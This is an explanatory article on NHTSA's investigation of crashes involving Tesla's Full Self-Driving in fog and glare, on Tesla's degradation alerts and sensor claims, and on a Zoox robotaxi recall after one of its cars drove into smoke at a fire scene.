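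The most detailed public case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not determined that the cars have a safety defect.

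NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

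Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began dropping radar in 2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, but would not necessarily have prevented them. It probably would not have changed the other six.

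The summary that opened the second stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concern to the updated system and adds six recent incidents for analysis. NHTSA believes the nine crashes may be an undercount for some periods, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for similar crashes. Neither summary gives the distance driven with FSD on in fog or glare, so readers cannot use them to calculate a crash rate or compare it with human drivers' rate in the same conditions.

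On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several centre on degradation detection. NHTSA asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between the first appearance of fog or glare, the system's recognition of it, and the alert. It also asked how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

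In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert is less annoying when it is false, but a driver who is looking away may miss it. NHTSA also asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety tests. It noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what the system could handle. It asked Tesla to justify public statements, such as the claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

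NHTSA also asked Tesla for counts of correct, false and missed detections for each software update since April 2023. Those counts would show whether reducing false braking in poor visibility made the system miss more vehicles.

### "Direct photon-counting" and "Radar Saves Us"

During an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The term suggests that the software uses the sensor chip's raw readings instead of a finished image, which could preserve faint differences that image processing discards. Using raw readings could not restore a saturated pixel or remove noise from scattered light, as the earlier glare example showed, so Tesla's claim to eliminate the degradation seems too strong. NHTSA asked for a technical description, the test results, and the hardware and software versions that have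 the feature.

NHTSA separately requested the messages, test records and source data related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency wrote that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using vision alone.

The document's contents are not public, so Electrek is guessing from the title when it says the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss. The document could describe a few incidents, a proposal or a systematic comparison, and only a comparison would provide much evidence of how often radar helps.

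Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them, including those on photon-counting and "Radar Saves Us", to 23 September. As of early December 2026, neither a public version of Tesla's reply nor a closing report appears to be available.

Much of the reply may remain confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so the agency published no version of it. In March 2026, Tesla made a similar request for marked parts of its data on eight incidents.

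### A car with nobody to warn

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over when its view degrades, so it has to detect the problem and choose a safe response itself, perhaps with remote help. A Zoox recall shows what can happen when a car fails to do this.

On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox car approached heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Firefighters had not yet closed the road with cones. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove into the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away. It stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. The company identified no injuries and found no similar event in its records.

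Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its robotaxis in use on public roads because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". As a temporary measure, the company strengthened its existing precautions to keep cars away from active fires. On 15 July it released new software to the fleet, which it said improved an existing ability to handle smoke.

Zoox left the cause field of the report blank and did not state what each sensor recorded. The car carries cameras, lidar and radar, so having several kinds of sensor was evidently not enough. Smoke scatters both visible light and lidar's infrared light, so it can cause cameras and lidar to fail together. Radar waves pass through smoke, so the radar may detect a fire engine behind it but cannot detect the smoke itself. Software that treats smoke as a solid object will brake for every cloud of steam from a manhole, while software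 that filters it out as noise may drive into a fire scene.

The smoke is also evidence about the road ahead. A human driver would suspect a fire and slow down before knowing what lay behind the smoke. A driverless car similarly needs to treat a hidden stretch of road as possibly occupied and lower its speed to match the distance it can see. The hard braking suggests that the Zoox car recognised the danger late.

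A remote worker depends largely on the car's own sensors, so smoke that hides the road from the car may hide it from the worker too. Remote guidance is therefore better suited to moving a stopped car than to keeping a car from driving into smoke at speed.

Companies can also restrict where and when their cars drive, as Waymo did after its flood recall. This reduces exposure to known conditions, but smoke can appear on any street without warning. In a July 2026 letter to driverless-car companies, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions, according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*. He called the failure to detect and handle them a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for such a weakness.

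NHTSA aims to complete competency standards for driverless cars before the end of President Trump's current term, according to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. No federal standard yet specifies how poor a driverless car's view may get before the car must slow down or stop.
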